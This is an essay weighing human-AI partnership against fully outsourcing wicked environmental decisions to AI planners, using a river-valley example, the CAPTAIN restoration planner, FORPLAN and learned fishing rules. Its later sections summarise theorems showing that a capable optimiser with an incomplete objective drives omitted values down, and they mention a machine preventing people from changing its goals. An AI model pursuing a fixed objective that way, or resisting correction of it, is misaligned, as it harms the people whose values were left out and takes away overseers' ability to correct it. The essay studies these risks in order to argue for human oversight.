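# Human-machine partnership versus full outsourcing of wicked-problem decisions to AI systems

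## Wicked problems, and the difference between partnership and outsourcing

A wicked problem is a public problem with no agreed formulation, no stopping point and no decisive test of a solution. Two Berkeley professors gave the idea its standard form in 1973, and researchers have since applied it to urban poverty, public health, forestry and climate change. It fits many socio-ecological decisions, which concern planning, using, restoring or conserving an environment that people live in and depend on. The officials, planners and residents who make these decisions can now use AI systems that forecast, search through options and draft plans. They could hand the whole decision to such a system, or work with it and make the choice themselves.

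### Ten properties and a river

The term "wicked problems" reached print in *Wicked Problems* (Churchman, 1967), an editorial in a management journal. Churchman credited it to Horst Rittel, a colleague in architecture who had suggested it at a seminar. His worry, which still largely applies, was that practitioners of operations research, the use of mathematics to improve how organisations run, would solve one piece of a messy social problem and leave the rest to a manager. Churchman wrote that this tamed only the growl, so that the problem "no longer shows its teeth before it bites." Telling the manager that the answer is partial does not help much, because a large computer program and months of expensive data collection give the impression that most of the problem has been solved.

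Six years later, Rittel and Webber (1973) listed ten properties of wicked problems in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*. In an invented case that illustrates them, farmers, a growing city and a wetland all depend on one river, and a run of dry years leaves too little water for all three.

1. *The problem has no definitive formulation.* Farmers see a shortage of reservoirs, the city sees wasteful irrigation, and ecologists see a river that people have overdrawn for fifty years.
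2. *It has no stopping rule.* No reading on a gauge tells the river authority that it has finished. Work stops when the money or the patience runs out.
3. *Solutions are good or bad, not true or false.* Cutting the farmers' share by a fifth is neither a correct answer nor a mistake in arithmetic.
4. *There is no immediate test of a solution, and no ultimate one.* The reeds may recover in three years while the farm villages empty over twenty.
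5. *Every attempt counts.* Nobody builds a dam on trial, and a farmer who sells up after one dry season does not return when the authority withdraws the rule.
6. *Nobody can list all the options.* Water trading, new crops, leak repair and paying farmers to leave fields dry are all possible, and someone may think of another tomorrow.
7. *Each case is essentially unique.* A rule that worked on the next river worked with other soils, other laws and other grudges.
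8. *Each problem is a symptom of another.* Behind the shortage stand crop subsidies, house building and a warming climate.
9. *The choice of explanation settles the remedy.* If the canals leak, the answer is concrete. If the crops are too thirsty, it is different crops.
10. *The planner has no right to be wrong.* A scientist can publish a hypothesis that fails. When the authority's plan fails, other people lose their farms.

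Angling the turbines of a wind farm to get the most energy from them is a tame problem with fixed rules. Each turbine leaves a trail of slower air behind it, so turning the front ones slightly off the wind can raise the output of the whole farm. Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Position*, uses the case to show that not every sustainability problem is wicked, because here the objective is clear, the system's boundaries are stable, and anyone can measure success directly. Engineers who tried the method for several months on a working farm estimated the gain at 1.2% (±0.4) across all wind speeds. Nobody could report a percentage gain for the river, because the parties have not agreed on what to measure.

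In 1973, Rittel and Webber described an idealised planning system that would run continuously, searching out goals, forecasting changes, inventing strategies, simulating the consequences, monitoring results and correcting its own errors. Levine, who teaches their paper in a public policy course, quotes the passage in *can AI solve "wicked problems"?* and remarks that many people now imagine AI working this way. Rittel and Webber wrote that everyone knows "such a planning system is unattainable", and that it is "even questionable whether such a planning system is desirable." Better technology could make such a system attainable, but it would not by itself settle whether anyone should want one.

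### Is there such a thing as a wicked problem?

The concept of a wicked problem has serious critics. In *The wicked, wicked problems*, the philosophers Arrhenius and Roussos object that the 1973 list contrasts social planning with a caricature of science, in which problems are well defined, the possible answers can be counted and the method has a definite end point. Natural science is seldom so tidy. Climate modellers, for example, make technical choices with large political consequences when they estimate how much the planet will eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubles. Social science can also do more than Rittel and Webber supposed. Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee shared the 2019 economics prize for field experiments on how to relieve poverty, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that social policy has no scientific basis.

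Arrhenius and Roussos also call the list a hodgepodge of truisms, features of decisions in general and confused points, so loose that, depending on the reading, either every societal problem is wicked or almost none is. The criticism is fair, because any river is essentially unique too, and most bridge designers could not list all their options either.

The looseness of the ten properties weakens the evidence that environmental disputes are wicked. In *Wicked conflict*, Mason, Pollard and colleagues (2018) examined eight conservation conflicts on five continents, including one between wetland protection and farming, and found that all eight met most of the properties. Early-career researchers had each brought a case of their own to the workshop that produced the assessment, and such loose criteria made high scores hard to avoid. The cases themselves are more persuasive than the count. On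 the Scottish island of Islay, goose numbers rose from 20,000 to more than 40,000 in thirty years, and farmers receive payments for the crops they lose. The payments reduce the damage to farmers but don't resolve the clash of values behind the conflict.

Turnbull and Hoppe (2018), in *Problematizing 'wickedness'*, go further and reject the notion of wickedness. They argue that policy scholars had better accounts of public problems before 1973, and that a problem is hard mainly because of the political distance between the people questioning it. *The politicality of problem structuring*, a later paper by Hoppe and Turnbull, denies that wickedness is a fixed property of anything. The same problem can look hopeless now and orderly in ten years, after professionals have broken it into parts and the parties have moved closer together. It can also look orderly because somebody powerful has declared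 it so.

These criticisms do little damage to the part of the idea that matters for AI. A field experiment can tell the river authority what a higher water price does to planting. It cannot tell the authority whether the farms or the wetland should go short. And the critics themselves keep a scale in place of the label. Hoppe and Turnbull sort problems by how certain the relevant knowledge is and how far people agree on norms and values, and Pérez-Ortiz grades wickedness along the same two lines. The river supplies an example of each combination:

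| | People agree on values | People dispute values |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge is good** | Timing the sluice gates to deliver an agreed flow | Dividing a known volume of water between farms and city |
| **Knowledge is poor** | Bringing back a fish that everyone wants, when nobody knows why it vanished | Deciding what the valley should become as the climate dries |

Problems can be more or less wicked, depending on whether values are disputed, knowledge is missing, or both. ANZSOG's *Wicked and less wicked problems* (2021) summarises John Alford and Brian Head's argument that treating all hard problems as equally wicked produces one-size-fits-all remedies and leaves people unsure where to start. Researchers at the Dutch institute TNO reviewed 25 earlier classifications and found a similar distinction between the complexity of the system and the differences among the parties. TNO's *Beyond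 'wicked problems'* (2026) recommends modelling and scenarios when the main difficulty is the system's complexity, and dialogue and participation when it is the parties' differences. AI can plainly take on the modelling.

Levine's sorting of the ten properties includes a category that the table leaves out. Besides lack of knowledge and moral choice, some of the difficulty concerns responsibility and legitimacy: who has the standing to decide, and who answers for the result. Even if everyone in a valley agreed about facts and values, somebody would still need the authority to sign the order.

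### From delegation to full outsourcing

Delegation means handing any part of a decision to a machine. A water authority that lets software forecast next week's inflow has delegated part of its decision, and few people would object. Full outsourcing means delegating the whole decision. The AI system frames the problem, sets the trade-offs between farms, city and wetland, chooses an allocation and revises it the following year, without needing anyone's agreement. In a partnership, people and AI share the work, and people keep authority over the goals and the choice.

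Two further terms describe how closely a person supervises an AI system. A system has a human in the loop if a person must approve its output before it takes effect, as when an engineer signs off on each week's water release. It has a human on the loop if it acts by itself while a person watches and can step in, as when the gates move automatically but the engineer can override them from the control room.

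The loop terms roughly rank arrangements from most to least human involvement, but they cover only the moment of action, not who decided how much wetland a tonne of rice is worth. If an engineer signs every release under priorities that a machine set and nobody reviewed, the arrangement is close to full outsourcing. It is still a partnership when a machine runs the gates, with an engineer watching, under a plan that the whole valley negotiated and can reopen, even though the machine makes nearly all the individual moves.

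### Xiang's wise machine

Arguments for keeping people involved usually assume a machine with obvious gaps. Xiang (2023), a geographer who edits a journal on socio-ecological practice, instead imagines a machine that can deal with wicked problems alone. It is based on AlphaZero, a program from the AI laboratory DeepMind that taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. AlphaZero had the rules and no human strategy, and it came to outplay both the top human players and the specialist programs. Xiang's imagined version, AlphaZero-Ecophronesis, teaches itself ecophronesis in a virtual world. Ecophronesis is Xiang's word for practical wisdom about the environment, the ability to make morally sound and workable choices in a particular place.

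The management scientist Russell Ackoff told a conference in 1988 that people would never be able to assign the generation of wisdom to automata, and that wisdom might be what separates people from machines. Xiang acknowledges that if AlphaZero-Ecophronesis existed, that distinction would blur or vanish, and AI would no longer be confined to tame problems.

The scenario then unfolds in six steps. Practitioners team up with the machine, believing that nobody should completely outsource wicked problems to it, "however competent it may be". They study the wisdom it has generated and combine it with their own, much as board-game players improved by studying AlphaZero. The combined wisdom avoids many known biases of human judgement and reaches a level people could not have reached alone. With its help, the practitioners turn some wicked problems into tame ones by removing all ten properties, make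 others less wicked by removing a few, and invent new strategies for what remains. New variants of wicked problems keep appearing, so the team goes on learning and acting, and both partners improve. Finally, the practitioners come to see the machine as a partner rather than a rival or a "marvelous toy", as two foresters once called a short-lived planning model at the US Forest Service.

In the opening step, Xiang states the refusal to outsource as a belief that the practitioners hold and gives little argument for it. In the middle steps, Xiang explains what people would gain from the machine, which is a reason to consult it, but says almost nothing about how the machine's work would suffer without people. The board-game precedent doesn't help, since AlphaZero played at its level without them. The only alternative to partnership that Xiang describes is a rivalry in which humans and machines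 fight for supremacy. Xiang never considers a competent, cooperative machine that does the whole job alone, though a defender of partnership has to show why partnership is better than that.

Churchman's warning about taming only the growl of a wicked problem also applies to the taming step. Better knowledge might remove some of the ten properties, but a dispute over values ends only if the parties come to agree or someone overrules them, and Xiang does not say which.

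### Reasons that expire and reasons that do not

No existing system is AlphaZero-Ecophronesis, but in late 2026 AI incompetence is a weak basis for a case against outsourcing. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with the company's model Claude. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, whose software checks every step of a proof, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The strongest models also work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

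In the debate over AI judges, the legal scholars Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) noted in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* that human judgement is usually defended by its outcomes, since people catch errors of interpretation that machines miss. They found this defence plausible at the time but expected that it "will wear thin as technology evolves", so they proposed another, role-reversibility, that does not depend on who gets better results. They argue that in a democracy, those who make a decision should be open to having such a decision made about them. A machine cannot meet this condition because, unlike a juror, it could never stand trial. In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) hold that this argument applies even if machines become "demonstrably superior in every utilitarian sense".

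The arguments about the river divide in the same way. Some reasons for human involvement weaken as AI improves, and others would hold however capable AI became. We can test each reason by supposing that Xiang's imaginary machine exists and checking whether the reason still holds. A hydrologist should check the forecasts because the model makes mistakes, but this reason weakens as models improve. Farmers should have a say because they know which fields flood, but this reason lasts only until someone puts their knowledge into the data. A wiser machine would not weaken the argument that families about to lose their water are entitled to a decision from people who must answer to them, just as it would not settle Rittel and Webber's doubt about whether an automated planning system is desirable.

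The reasons are not always easy to sort, because one that looks permanent may not be. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility matters because of the ends it serves, and that AI judges might achieve those ends another way. If this is right, what looked like an objection in principle depends on what machines can do.

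Levine also doubts the sharp line, but for a different reason. Levine tentatively compares an AI system to a market, a science or a body of law, because people made it and it can cope with complexity and with disagreement about values. Chatbots that decline to settle wicked problems do so because their developers have so far told them to. Levine fears that people will come to accept AI systems' answers because they arrive instantly and cost little, and because human answers are not clearly better. People would then lose the intrinsic value of deciding for themselves, and more capable AI makes that loss more likely.

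## How an AI planner is given its goals

An AI planner tries to maximise an objective function, a formula that scores every outcome the planner could bring about. Writing one is easy for a wind farm, but in the river valley the farmers, the city and the ecologists would each write a different one. Somebody has to choose a version before the machine can plan anything, so it works towards a fixed goal while these groups still disagree about what the goal should be.

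### A forest on a grid

CAPTAIN (Conservation Area Prioritization Through Artificial INtelligence) is a program that chooses which degraded land to restore. It uses reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, usually in a simulation, to choose actions that earn a high score, or reward. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Ecological Restoration for Climate and Biodiversity* (Silvestro, Goria and colleagues, 2026) adapts the program to pursue three aims at once: storing carbon, saving threatened species and keeping costs down.

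The planner works on a map divided into square cells. The training map is 128 by 128 cells, each 25 km wide, with the real coastline, elevation and climate of part of Central and South America. The species are invented, and each has a preferred climate, a growth rate, a sensitivity to disturbance, a spread rate, and an amount of carbon per plant. Herbs tend to grow fast and hold little carbon, and trees the reverse. Each cell has a disturbance level between 0 and 1 and a restoration cost, which is usually higher where the damage is worse. The team put the most expensive 5% of cells off limits to represent towns and infrastructure that can't be moved.

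Time passes in steps of roughly a year. At each step, the program updates the number of plants of each species in each cell:

N(new) = the smaller of N(old) × (1 − Sδ) × G + I and K

Here S is the species' sensitivity, δ the disturbance in the cell, G the growth rate, I the number of seedlings arriving from other cells, and K the most plants the cell can hold. If a cell has 40 plants, a sensitivity of 0.5, a disturbance of 0.6, a growth rate of 1.2 and two arrivals, the next count is 40 × 0.7 × 1.2 + 2 = 35.6, so the population is shrinking. Restoring the cell immediately sets the disturbance to zero, and the count rises to 50 if the cell has room.

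One small neural network scores every cell on the map, and in each round the program restores the 100 cells with the highest scores. The network's 16 inputs for each cell include the disturbance there and nearby, the carbon the cell could regain, the cost, the threatened species present, and the species that no restored cell yet contains. These inputs feed a layer of three nodes, then a layer of two, then a single output, with 56 connections in all. After 30 rounds the program has restored 3,000 cells, about 30% of the land, in line with a restoration target that 196 countries have adopted for 2030.

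Training adjusts the strengths of those connections. The program changes them at random, runs eight simulated landscapes in parallel to measure the resulting reward, and shifts the strengths toward the changes that earned more reward than the running average. It repeats this 5,000 times. Training includes no examples of good plans, so the network learns which land to restore only from the reward.

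The method searches well. Simple rules, such as restoring the cells with the largest number of threatened species relative to cost, gave substantially worse results in the same simulations, and a larger network gave no significant improvement.

### Turning biodiversity into a number

The reward is a weighted sum:

R = w_C R_C + w_X R_X + w_ε R_ε

R_C is the carbon term, R_X the biodiversity term and R_ε the budget term, and the designers set each weight w. The carbon term measures the share of lost carbon that a plan recovers. If a landscape held 1,000 units of carbon in its natural state and holds 600 now, a plan that brings it to 700 recovers a quarter of the loss. The budget term is 1 minus the plan's cost as a fraction of a large reference budget.

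Biodiversity is harder to reduce to a number. Silvestro and colleagues cite a compendium of over 570 ways to measure it, and choosing a different measure from the one they used would have led to a different plan. Colombia's credit market counts each hectare as one unit of biodiversity, whatever lives there, so any plan that restores 3,000 cells scores about the same. In *Reflections from the Workshop on AI-Assisted Decision Making for Conservation*, Xu, Rolf and colleagues (2023) also warn about counting protected land, because an area can have protected status without good management or enough money.

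CAPTAIN's measure sorts species into five classes of extinction risk, modelled on the international Red List. For each species, it multiplies the share of the population inside restored cells by the weight of the species' class, then divides by 121, the sum of the five weights. The last column of the table gives the reward for bringing 30% of a species' plants inside restored cells.

| Extinction risk | Weight | Reward for 30% |
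|---|---|---|
| Least Concern | 1 | 0.0025 |
| Near Threatened | 8 | 0.0198 |
| Vulnerable | 16 | 0.0397 |
| Endangered | 32 | 0.0793 |
| Critically Endangered | 64 | 0.1587 |

The same work is worth 64 times as much for a Critically Endangered species as for a Least Concern one. No field measurement could produce that number. Silvestro and colleagues note that several other conservation metrics also give more weight to species at higher risk, which is a good argument for the order of the weights but does little to justify their size. Someone who thought common species deserved more attention, because they do most of the pollinating and feeding in an ecosystem, could set the weights to 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and get a different map.

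Even small details of the formula involve judgements of this kind. The paper describes an average across the species in each class, but the printed equation adds them up. The test landscapes began with, on average, 30 Critically Endangered species and 87 Least Concern ones. One Critically Endangered species counts for 64 times as much as one Least Concern species if the program adds, and about 186 times as much if it averages, because each species in a small class makes up more of the average.

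The measure also gives credit for where a population is, whether or not it has grown. A plan can score well by restoring lightly damaged cells where a rare plant already lives, which also tend to be cheap to restore. This may be a sensible way to protect the plant, but it does not necessarily bring it back.

### What the weights decide

Suppose there is money to restore one of two sites. Site A scores 0.8 on carbon and 0.2 on biodiversity, and site B scores 0.5 and 0.6. If carbon has weight w, biodiversity has weight 1 − w, and cost is ignored, site A's total is 0.2 + 0.6w and site B's is 0.6 − 0.1w. Site A therefore scores higher only if w is greater than 4/7, or about 0.57. With equal weights, B scores 0.55 and A scores 0.50. Two people could agree on every fact about both sites and still choose differently, because a carbon weight of 0.55 favors B and a weight of 0.6 favors A.

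Equal weights are no more neutral than any others, because their effect depends on the scales. If an analyst measures carbon against a reference twice as large, the carbon scores halve to 0.4 and 0.25. The options are the same, but A now ranks first only if the carbon weight is above 8/11, or about 0.73.

Silvestro and colleagues trained five versions of the planner and ran each on 100 simulated landscapes with 500 species. Every version gave the budget a weight of 0.5 and divided the other 0.5 between carbon and biodiversity, ranging from all carbon to all biodiversity. The carbon-only version raised stored carbon by 24% on average, and the biodiversity-only version raised it by just over 11%. Under the carbon-only version, 30% of species moved to a lower risk class. Under the versions that gave biodiversity any weight, even a quarter of carbon's, 71% to 76% of species did.

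In these simulations, a small weight on biodiversity led to a large gain in biodiversity. Some of the effect may come from the scales, as in the two-site example. Some may also come from how the team measured success, since a species moves to a lower risk class when restored cells cover more of its natural range, which is close to what the biodiversity reward is given for.

The team then applied the planner to the Atlantic Forest of eastern South America, using data on more than 3,800 tree and shrub species. The planner picked 4,800 cells, each 10 km wide, under three sets of weights. The ranges come from 30 runs that filled gaps in the data in different ways.

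| | Carbon only | Equal weights | Biodiversity only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon gained, tonnes per hectare | 69.3–70 | 54.3–58.8 | 30.1–36.9 |
| Species found in no restored cell | 42–55 | 3–16 | 2–8 |

Moving from carbon alone to equal weights for carbon and biodiversity gives up about 18% of the carbon and cuts the number of unprotected species to about a seventh. Errors in the simulated ecosystem could shift these figures, but the direction is plausible because many threatened trees grow slowly or stay small. The weights also affect whose land is selected, since only 34.5% of the cells chosen for carbon alone were also chosen for biodiversity alone.

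The cost figures also contain a judgement about people. For the Atlantic Forest, the team estimated cost by averaging travel time to towns, elevation and the market value of crops, so a plot that feeds a family but sells little looks cheap to restore.

Four of the paper's eight authors, Silvestro, Goria, Sterner and Antonelli, co-founded Captain Technologies, the company behind the software. They have a commercial interest in showing that such planning works and that it can price biodiversity credits, which they also attempt in the paper. The code and data are public, so others can check the results.

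Credit prices can also act as weights. The team priced carbon so that the carbon-only plan broke even. At that price, the biodiversity-only plan recovered only about half its costs from carbon income. The plan that gave biodiversity a small weight lost 10% on carbon income alone, but it gained more than 10% once each species rescued from the threatened classes earned the same as one unit of carbon credit. A restoration company that followed those prices would be using weights that buyers and regulators had set.

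### FORPLAN and the forests as a constraint

The US Forest Service began planning with an optimisation model more than forty years ago. The National Forest Management Act of 1976 called for detailed forest plans made with public involvement. To prepare them, the Service placed analysts in nearly all of its 121 national forest headquarters. *National Forest Planning is Promoting US Forest Service Acceptance of Operations Research* reports that middle managers came to value the analysts' models after some early criticism. The main model, FORPLAN, used linear programming, a method that finds the best mix of activities when the objective and the limits are all proportional relationships. *Brief history of systems analysis in forest resources* (2015) lists it after a 1971 timber model and before its successor, SPECTRUM, from 1995. FORPLAN was meant to emphasise land allocation, multiple uses and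 the environment more than the older models had.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Forest Service Planning* (1992), a report for the US Congress, explains that the objective function of the FORPLAN model was to maximise present net value. This is the value of everything the forest produces minus the costs, with future amounts counted for less than present ones. A use of the forest therefore needed a price to count towards this value. Timber had a price, but endangered species, healthy watersheds and beautiful views did not, so they entered the model only as constraints, or limits a plan had to respect.

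A planning model treats a constraint differently from a goal. Suppose the model must keep at least 20,000 acres of old forest, and logging the rest is profitable. Its best plan keeps exactly 20,000 acres, because any old forest beyond that minimum adds nothing to the plan's score, however much the public wants it. The Office of Technology Assessment objected that this arrangement made sustaining ecosystems a restriction on production when it should have been a purpose of managing the forests.

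Congress had rejected economic efficiency as the main consideration for the national forests, but planning still emphasised it. The Office held FORPLAN only partly responsible and also blamed the wording of the laws, budgets that Congress set resource by resource, and national targets for timber. It thought the model could still be useful alongside other tools.

The Forest Service's own review was similarly mixed. Hoekstra, Alward and colleagues (1990), in *Analytical Tools and Information*, judged the methods fundamentally sound but found little confidence in the data and confusion about what the plans were supposed to decide. Of 40 regional offices and forests that answered a questionnaire, 28 agreed on a list of seven required decisions, and at least 12 had been unable to deal satisfactorily with at least one of those decisions. Kent, Bare and colleagues (1991), in *Natural Resource Land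 Management Planning Using Large-Scale Linear Programs*, concluded that after nine years of use the system worked technically but troublesome issues remained.

Some of FORPLAN's faults reflected the technology of its time. It handled maps badly, ignored risk and could not represent a sudden, irreversible change in an ecosystem. CAPTAIN handles spatial data much better, and later systems will improve on it. But the confusion about purposes had nothing to do with computing power. The Office of Technology Assessment gave two reasons for using such models to support decisions rather than make them: the results are only estimates, and people are responsible for the decisions. Better models weaken the first reason, but the responsibility remains human.

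CAPTAIN moves biodiversity from the constraints to the objective, which addresses the main complaint about FORPLAN. But Silvestro and colleagues say that the needs and knowledge of Indigenous and local communities should also be included, and they suggest limiting the candidate sites, adding constraints or restricting the list of species. Most of these methods treat the communities' needs as limits on the plan, as FORPLAN treated the owls. A constraint can protect a community well, sometimes better than a weight in the objective, because the planner cannot trade it away. However, doing more for the community than the constraint requires does not count toward the objective.

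### When the formula leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about what happens to a value that is in neither the objective nor the constraints. The theorem assumes a person who cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Because resources are limited, beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives a machine an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the machine pursues it as far as possible.

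If the machine's changes settle into a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible level. This is not always disastrous, but by the main theorem, full optimisation will push the person to or below any given level of wellbeing, however low, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The proof starts from the state that scores best on the machine's objective among all those the person would find acceptable. The machine can always raise its score from there by taking a little more from the omitted attribute and using it to increase a listed one, so its best state lies outside the acceptable ones.

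The result depends on a mathematical condition called compactness. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or bad. The condition holds, for example, when each extra unit of a good thing adds less and less value relative to the resources it uses.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a website that recommends content, and the same arithmetic applies to a restoration plan. Suppose people care equally about carbon, biodiversity, grazing land and farm jobs, and the squares of the four scores cannot add up to more than 100. The plan starts with carbon and biodiversity at 2 each and the other two at about 6.8, for a total of 17.6. The planner's formula includes only carbon and biodiversity. The total rises at first, reaching 20 when all four scores are 5. The planner continues because its score is still rising, and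 stops with carbon and biodiversity at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start, while the planner's score has more than tripled.

The loss is limited here because grazing and jobs cannot fall below zero. CAPTAIN, a real planner, is also limited. It can only remove disturbance from a fixed number of cells, so the theorem gives no reason to expect it to ruin a region. Its carbon-only version is a rough test of what happens to an omitted value. Biodiversity had no weight in that version and did much worse than in the others, but the number of threatened species still fell by about 25%, because land restored for carbon is also habitat. An omitted value can benefit for a while from the pursuit of a listed one, but the formula does not guarantee this.

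The theorem also points to two remedies. If the machine can leave every unlisted attribute unchanged, any gain on its objective is a real gain. This is hard to arrange when nobody has a full list of what to leave alone. The other remedy is to let people revise the objective as they see what is happening. Small steps will then make things better until the most important attributes matter equally, provided that the machine gives up an unlisted good only to get more of a listed one and the list always contains whatever people currently care about most. The machine must not change the world faster than people can respond or stop them from changing its goals. A river authority could use this remedy for water allocations that it reviews every year. It would help less with changes that are hard to reverse, such as a new dam or farmers selling their land.

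Unlike most arguments for human involvement, the theorem describes a danger that grows as the machine improves. A weak planner with an incomplete formula might stop near the point where all four scores are 5 because it cannot find anything better, while a strong one continues until it reaches the formula's maximum.

The theorem also assumes a single person with a settled idea of what is good. In the river valley, a formula that is complete for the ecologist may leave out most of what the farmer cares about.

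### Could AI learn the weights from people?

A defender of outsourcing could accept this and reply that nobody has to write the weights by hand. An AI system could show people pairs of plans, record which they prefer and work out the weights that best explain their choices. Someone who picks site A over site B reveals a carbon weight above 4/7, and further pairs would narrow the range. A more capable system could ask better questions and notice concerns that people had not thought to mention.

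This is a good reply for one person with stable preferences, and it could well produce a better formula than a committee of modellers would. It has two problems when used to hand over the whole decision.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study fixed objectives that score outcomes, including ones learned from people's choices. These objectives only approximate what people want. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system that maximises almost any such approximation will cause a catastrophe, unless the objective contains an impractically large amount of information about people's real preferences. By a catastrophe they mean a result far worse than a system acting in ignorance would produce. The harm comes from the system's skill at pursuing a slightly wrong goal. An incompetent coding agent at a power company,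 for example, does little damage because it would struggle to write a change that anyone accepted.

The theorem's conditions are strong, and it concerns systems far more powerful than a network with 56 connections. Marklund and colleagues also show that limiting a system's capabilities by the right amount gives valuable results, which is roughly what CAPTAIN's designers have done. The theorem matters more for a machine like Xiang's AlphaZero-Ecophronesis. It does not apply to a system whose objective people keep correcting, but in that case people are still supplying the goals.

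The second problem would remain even if the machine learned everyone's preferences perfectly. Suppose five people must choose between sites A and B. Three give carbon a weight of 0.7 and two give it 0.3. The average is 0.54, which is below 4/7, so a planner that averages the weights restores site B. In a vote, site A wins by three to two. Both methods use the same accurate information. Choosing between them means deciding how much a strong minority view should count against a majority, and a record of individual preferences can't settle that. People's weights can also change when they hear each other's reasons, and a system that learned from last year's choices would not reflect the change.

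### Leaving the choice open

The more promising reply is that the planner can work out the best plan for many different sets of weights, without choosing among them, and show people the results. These plans form a trade-off curve, on which getting more of one thing means giving up some of another. The machine does the searching, which it does well, and people choose a point on the curve. CAPTAIN's five versions already work this way, and figures like those for the Atlantic Forest could change minds in a public debate about the weights. Someone who cares mainly about carbon might well accept 18% less of it to protect dozens more tree species.

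This division of labour makes a stronger case for partnership than for outsourcing. Silvestro and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they call the plans that combine several aims "socially optimal". Each plan is the best the training could find for the weights it was given, but no one consulted the public about those weights.

The curve also offers fewer choices than it seems to. People can trade off only the things on its axes, which here are carbon, cost and one of the 570 measures of biodiversity. A weighted sum can also hide some options. If the earlier example included a site C, with 0.62 on carbon and 0.4 on biodiversity, it would be better than A for biodiversity and better than B for carbon, and both sides might accept it as a compromise. But no set of weights gives C the highest total, so a planner that varies only the weights will never show it. This matters a great deal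 when the choice is between three possible dams, but less in a plan with thousands of cells, where the planner can mix some land like A with some like B. Other search methods can find such compromises if the designers think to use them.

Adding axes for more values would make the picture fairer but harder to read. If weights move in steps of a tenth and must add up to 1, three values give 66 combinations and six give 3,003. No public meeting can compare 3,003 plans, so someone has to draw up a shortlist. For the Atlantic Forest, Silvestro and colleagues had cut the list to three before anyone living there could choose.

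## Planning for ecosystems that change and cannot be tested first

Even if the farmers, the city and the ecologists in the river valley all agreed to bring back a fish that vanished twenty years ago, somebody would still have to predict what each action would do. An AI planner can learn from past records, or by trial and error in a simulation. Either way, its predictions depend on the real river behaving like the one it learned from, and carrying out its plan may change how the river behaves. For example, a new dam changes the water temperature, and a new quota leads farmers to drill wells. Nobody can then return the river to its starting point for a second attempt.

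### Where the usual assumptions fail

Pérez-Ortiz lists twelve ways in which wicked problems violate the assumptions of standard AI methods. The river valley could provide an example of each.

| Mismatch | In the river valley |
|---|---|
| No stable objective | The city's priorities change after an election |
| Incompatible objectives | More water for the reeds means less for the rice |
| Changing environment | Snow that used to melt in May now melts in March |
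| Lock-in | Farmers plant orchards that need water every summer for decades |
| Tipping points | The wetland shrinks slowly for years, then turns to salt flat |
| Emergent behaviour | No single new well does harm, but together they dry up the springs |
| Deep uncertainty | Hydrologists disagree about how groundwater feeds the river |
| No safe trial and error | Nobody can drain the wetland to see what happens |
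| Open-ended change | An industry arrives that no planner had listed |
| Unrepresentative past data | The records contain no drought as long as the next one |
| Data shaped by the plan | After a cut, farmers pump from unmetered wells and recorded use falls |
| No agreed measure of success | The parties dispute whether a smaller, cleaner wetland is an improvement |

Three of the twelve difficulties are disputes over goals, and most of the others concern knowledge. AI researchers have partial tools for many of the twelve, but Pérez-Ortiz objects that researchers usually tackle one difficulty at a time.

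Pérez-Ortiz suggests a different remedy for each of four situations, depending on whether knowledge is good or poor and whether values are agreed or disputed. Ordinary optimisation is enough for the wind farm. Cameras that help rangers catch poachers work as intended, but they also record local people, so planners need to work out whom the system affects and show the trade-offs openly. With coral reef restoration, most people share the goal but nobody knows how a reef will respond to an unprecedented climate, so planners need to test their ideas against many possible futures. Precision agriculture, in which AI decides where to spray, water and fertilise, combines disputed goals with poor knowledge.

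A drone that reduces pesticide use on one field may still contribute to heavier use across agriculture, which measurements on that field would not show. Most smallholders cannot get the technology, and small farms grow roughly a third of the world's food. If large farms use it to expand at smallholders' expense, agriculture could move further towards growing single crops, which is associated with heavy pesticide use. Pérez-Ortiz presents this as a possibility that has not been measured.

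Self-driving cars show a rebound effect, in which people do more of an activity once a saving makes it cheaper or easier. According to research that Pérez-Ortiz cites, their more efficient driving cuts a car's operating emissions by an average of 21%. But households also travel an estimated 2% to 47% more, as people accept longer commutes and give up public transport. Travel would have to grow by about 27% to cancel the saving, so on these figures driving emissions could change by anything from a 19% fall to a 16% rise. When manufacturing and new infrastructure are included, self-driving electric cars emit about 8% more than ordinary electric ones, according to one estimate.

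Pérez-Ortiz infers from such cases that, when problems are wicked, AI systems that pursue efficiency or a narrow objective without explicitly considering feedback and long-term effects are more likely to make the wider system less stable than more stable. Evidence could refute this claim, and the paper proposes stress tests and monitoring to check it, but reports no results. The paper also proposes comparing conventional systems with Planet-Centered AI, Pérez-Ortiz's name for AI designed around whole ecosystems and their long-term course. That comparison would leave part of the claim untested, because conventional systems might do more good than harm even if the planet-centred ones did better.

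### What learned fishing rules achieved

Fisheries provide stronger evidence because agencies have set quotas by simple rules for decades, so researchers can compare a learned rule with them. One standard rule, constant escapement, leaves a fixed amount of fish in the water. If the target is 500 tonnes and a survey finds 620, the quota is 120. If the survey finds 450, the quota is zero. Another rule, constant mortality, takes the same fraction of the stock every year.

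In *Pretty darn good control*, Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning to train a small neural network to set catches in four simulated fisheries. The reward was the total catch over 200 years, with a penalty if any species fell to roughly a tenth or less of its natural level. With one species, the network learned constant escapement, a known rule that is probably the best or close to it. When there were three species and only one was fished, all the rules did about equally well.

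When boats caught two competing species that a third species ate, the learned rule earned more and caused fewer near-extinctions than either standard rule, because it cut fishing when the predator became scarce. It still outperformed both when the growth rate of one species halved over a century, a simple stand-in for climate change.

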